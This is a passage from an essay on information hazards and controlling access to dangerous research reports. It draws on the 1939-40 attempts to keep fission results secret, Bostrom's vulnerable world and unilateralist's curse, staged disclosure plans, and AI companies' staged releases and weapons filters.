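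Reports on candidate fields rarely contain blueprints, so they mostly create the second and third kinds of hazard. For example, a ranked list of a country's worst vulnerabilities shows both its defence ministry and its enemies where to focus.

The bit-counting method in Priced Guidance gives a rough estimate of how much a short hint helps. In its SkillNet example, the model found the right direction after 48.2 bits of help and the essence of the idea after 64.1. If one leaked sentence fully conveyed that direction, a model would need only about 16 more bits, and it would find the rest without help in at least about one attempt in 60,000. A well-funded laboratory could afford that many attempts. Without the sentence, the method guarantees a success rate of only one in 20 billion billion.

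A report can also harm the country that paid for it. Bostrom's example is the electromagnetic pulse weapon, which destroys electronics. The United States depends on electronics more than its adversaries do, so it might be better off if nobody developed such weapons. Britain has a similar reason to avoid drawing other countries' attention to sensors that could find its missile submarines. Even a country far ahead of its rivals can end up worse off by developing weapons faster. If it can't keep its secrets well enough to stay more than one generation ahead, each new generation makes war more destructive without lengthening its lead, because its rivals soon have the same weapons.

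Restricting access to the report reduces some dangers, but it increases the risk that a single government or company will gain a lead and use it against everybody else.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. He suggested keeping any such result from Germany. According to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means "that we may die of it".

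By mid-March, Columbia and a Paris group under Frédéric Joliot had both detected the neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's view, and Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the plan that Szilard and his friends then proposed to other laboratories. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

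Joliot refused. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away, if possible at all. He also expected somebody else to publish first, which could have cost his group the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The group doubted that copies circulating in four countries could be kept out of Germany. As far as the French knew, only two refugees were behind the plan, and Weart thinks the French would have found it more plausible if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Paris result merely confirmed earlier American work, so the secret already seemed to be out.

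Columbia then published too, which Szilard says was because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they were spreading, but it was Szilard who had told the physicist, in confidence.

On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate that each split releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote two separate letters to the authorities, and George Thomson warned the British government. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous. But the Paris paper set off official research in both Britain and Germany, so withholding it might have delayed both programs.

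The physicists did better in 1940:

| Result | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Calculations suggesting that a nuclear reactor could work | Szilard withheld his own paper. |
| A measurement showing that carbon would suit a reactor | Fermi thought secrecy absurd, but his department head asked him to withhold it and he did. |
| A prediction of the element later named plutonium | Louis Turner asked Szilard about publishing it, and Szilard persuaded him to wait. |
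| An experiment showing the first step towards that element | Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published it in June, because they had not seen the connection with fission. |

That last paper brought protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just arranged for journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee approved harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a few researchers. Breit promised to publish the sensitive papers later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

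Breit had several advantages over Szilard. He had the backing of an official scientific body, all the important papers passed through a few journals, and Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan.

The carbon measurement was probably the most valuable secret. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It's hard to be sure, because the German programme was also small and short of other resources.

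### What others inferred from the silence

Breit's committee kept the results secret, but outsiders could see that American physicists had stopped publishing them. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and noted that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little open research.

Georgy Flyorov, who wrote to Stalin about the missing papers in 1942, had a personal reason to notice the silence. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and no Americans had responded. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet bomb project, as saying that this silence helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb. The quote is weak evidence because it comes through a later American book. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*,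 it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Soviet spies had already obtained the British findings in 1941.

An agency that suddenly stops publishing on one subject takes the same risk. Suppose it produces 100 reports a year and withholds the five dangerous ones. A rival who works out which subjects are missing then knows which ones are dangerous. If the agency also withholds 20 harmless reports at random, each missing subject has only a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, but 20 useful reports go unread. Bostrom gives a less serious example of suppression that backfired. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, the book became a bestseller.

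### The case for wide access

Forethought thinks its proposed tools for forecasting and scenario planning are most likely to do good if many people have them. When everyone can get a similar analysis, governments and companies find it harder to mislead people or profit from their ignorance. In its paper on the intelligence explosion, Forethought also wants many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the most advanced AI, so that nobody gains extreme power that is hard to reverse.

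Forethought calls its support for the tools a judgement call worth revisiting. The tools could help people scheme at everyone else's expense. If forecasts keep improving with more computation, the richest users will get the best ones and could use them to outmanoeuvre others. Even if everyone has the same formal right to use the tools, a hedge fund could run ten thousand simulations while a local newspaper could afford only one quick forecast. Forethought expects the main users at first to be governments, companies and other organisations, partly because good results may need a lot of computing power.

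The tools can be widely available while some reports are restricted. Few people would object to a public forecast of a court case, even if they wanted to restrict an analysis of a new weapon. But a general-purpose tool can write the restricted analysis for anyone who asks, so this compromise works only if the tool refuses some requests.

### Bostrom's urn

In 2019 Bostrom gave an argument for much stronger controls. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example was a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from common materials. According to his *vulnerable world hypothesis*, continued invention will at some point make devastation very likely unless humanity becomes much better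 at preventing dangerous acts by individuals and states.

The danger grows with the number of people who could use the technology. If one person in a million would use it, the expected number of users is 8,000 when all eight billion people know how, but 0.01 when only 10,000 specialists do. Keeping the knowledge within a small group can therefore reduce the danger more than improving people's intentions.

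But nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. If each of the next 1,000 technical fields has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a black ball, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is. If each has a one-in-100,000 chance, that falls to 1 percent. We can't use history to judge which estimate is closer, because nobody would be here to study it if a black ball had already come out.

The remedy could also be dangerous. Preventing every individual from using a black ball might require constant surveillance of everyone, and Bostrom acknowledges that a government could abuse this. General restrictions would also slow down protective inventions such as vaccines. He therefore prefers to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which requires telling them apart early. Reports on candidate fields are useful for this because they let people assess a technology before anyone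 develops it, but the same danger is a reason to be careful about who reads them.

Secrecy has often served interests other than the public's. In his 2011 paper, Bostrom cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that officials with access to secrets gain status from them and so have a reason to exaggerate the need for secrecy. Kantrowitz also thought that openness would make a country militarily stronger, at least in peacetime. Secrecy can also keep information from people who need it, as happened when Lyman Briggs locked the British reports on the atomic bomb in his safe.

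### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten organisations have the same dangerous report, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of publishing it. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. With seven organisations, publication is still more likely than not.

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Even when every organisation means well and honestly estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm, some overestimate the good. The one with the most optimistic estimate publishes, whatever the others think.

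| Arrangement among the ten | Chance of publication |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 65% |
| All share one analysis and always reach the same decision | 10% |
| Publication needs six votes out of ten, cast independently | about 0.015% |

Fermi accepted a majority decision within his own group in 1939, but Joliot had never agreed to take part in a vote. An agreement has to include everyone who could publish, and it is easier to make before anyone has a result to announce.

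Giving every organisation a veto can block too many harmless reports. If each of ten organisations independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless report, at least one will block it 65 percent of the time. A majority vote makes it less likely that a few mistaken organisations will block a harmless report or release a dangerous one, provided that the voters don't all rely on the same mistaken analysis.

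AI could make the unilateralist's curse worse by letting more organisations generate the report. If 100 organisations can generate it and each independently has a 1 percent chance of publishing it, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

### Four points at which to restrict access

The safest time to stop a dangerous report is before the system writes it, because nobody can leak a report that doesn't exist. An agency can exclude some subjects entirely and have the system write one-sentence summaries of other candidate fields for a reviewer to approve. But the reviewer has to recognise the danger, and McMillan and Abelson missed it in their own experiment. A system that combines separate literatures, as Swanson did with fish oil, could also arrive at something dangerous from subjects that all seemed safe. The list of excluded subjects needs protection too, because it is itself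 an attention hazard.

A review after the work is complete can come too late. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on a flu virus that scientists had altered to spread between ferrets. One team had already described its result at a conference, and nobody had a workable way to give the details only to researchers who needed them. The board later supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. An agency should therefore choose its reviewers and the permitted readers before it has a report. Szilard also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing, and an agency could offer the same to analysts whose careers depend on it.

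One option is to show the results first to those who would need to defend against them. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell its maker privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. This works because the maker is easy to identify and can usually repair the flaw in time. It would be harder with submarine sensors, because the defenders would be rival countries with missile submarines, and building quieter submarines takes many years.

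**In stages.** The agency can start with a few readers and add more when certain conditions are met. For the sensors, the plan might be:

| Readers | What they receive | When the next group gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers | The full report | They agree that the claim is plausible. |
| Officials responsible for the submarines | The consequences and warning signs | Work on a countermeasure has begun. |
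| Engineers who can build the countermeasure | The technical sections they need | The countermeasure works, or a rival publishes the idea. |
| The public | A general summary | |

The plan also needs a date for reconsidering the restrictions, since officials may otherwise keep a report secret long after the reason has gone.

AI companies have tried several of these methods. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps during 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, while it watched for misuse. Two computer science graduates released their own copy of the largest version about three months before OpenAI did. In 2025 Anthropic added filters to Claude Opus 4 to block help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected companies and software maintainers so they could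 repair their systems first.

Two months later, the protests over the hidden limits on Fable 5 showed the risk of restricting access silently. If an agency removes dangerous parts from a report without saying so, readers could mistake a censored analysis for a complete one. The agency can mark the omission without describing what it removed, though readers will then know that the report contained something dangerous.

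### Why ideas are harder to control

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests, improve its filters and withdraw access. An agency can't do any of this with an idea that someone has already read, because the reader can repeat it in a sentence and there is no record of who is thinking about it.

Other people can also arrive at the same idea on their own. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* quotes physicists who wrote a book on nuclear fission after the war. They said any physicist could work out everything in it from the official American account of the bomb project and recent publications. The book still ran into trouble when they sent it to a publisher in 1946. It may have contained no secrets, but gathering scattered facts in one place saves the reader a lot of work. AI systems now do that kind of work for anyone who asks, so withholding a report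 will probably delay rivals less than it would have in 1946.

The time before rivals find an idea helps only if someone uses it to work on a defence. Suppose rivals will find the idea in two years and a defence takes five years to build. If an agency locks the report away, it will still be five years from a defence when they do. If it shows the report to the right engineers on the first day, it will be three years away.
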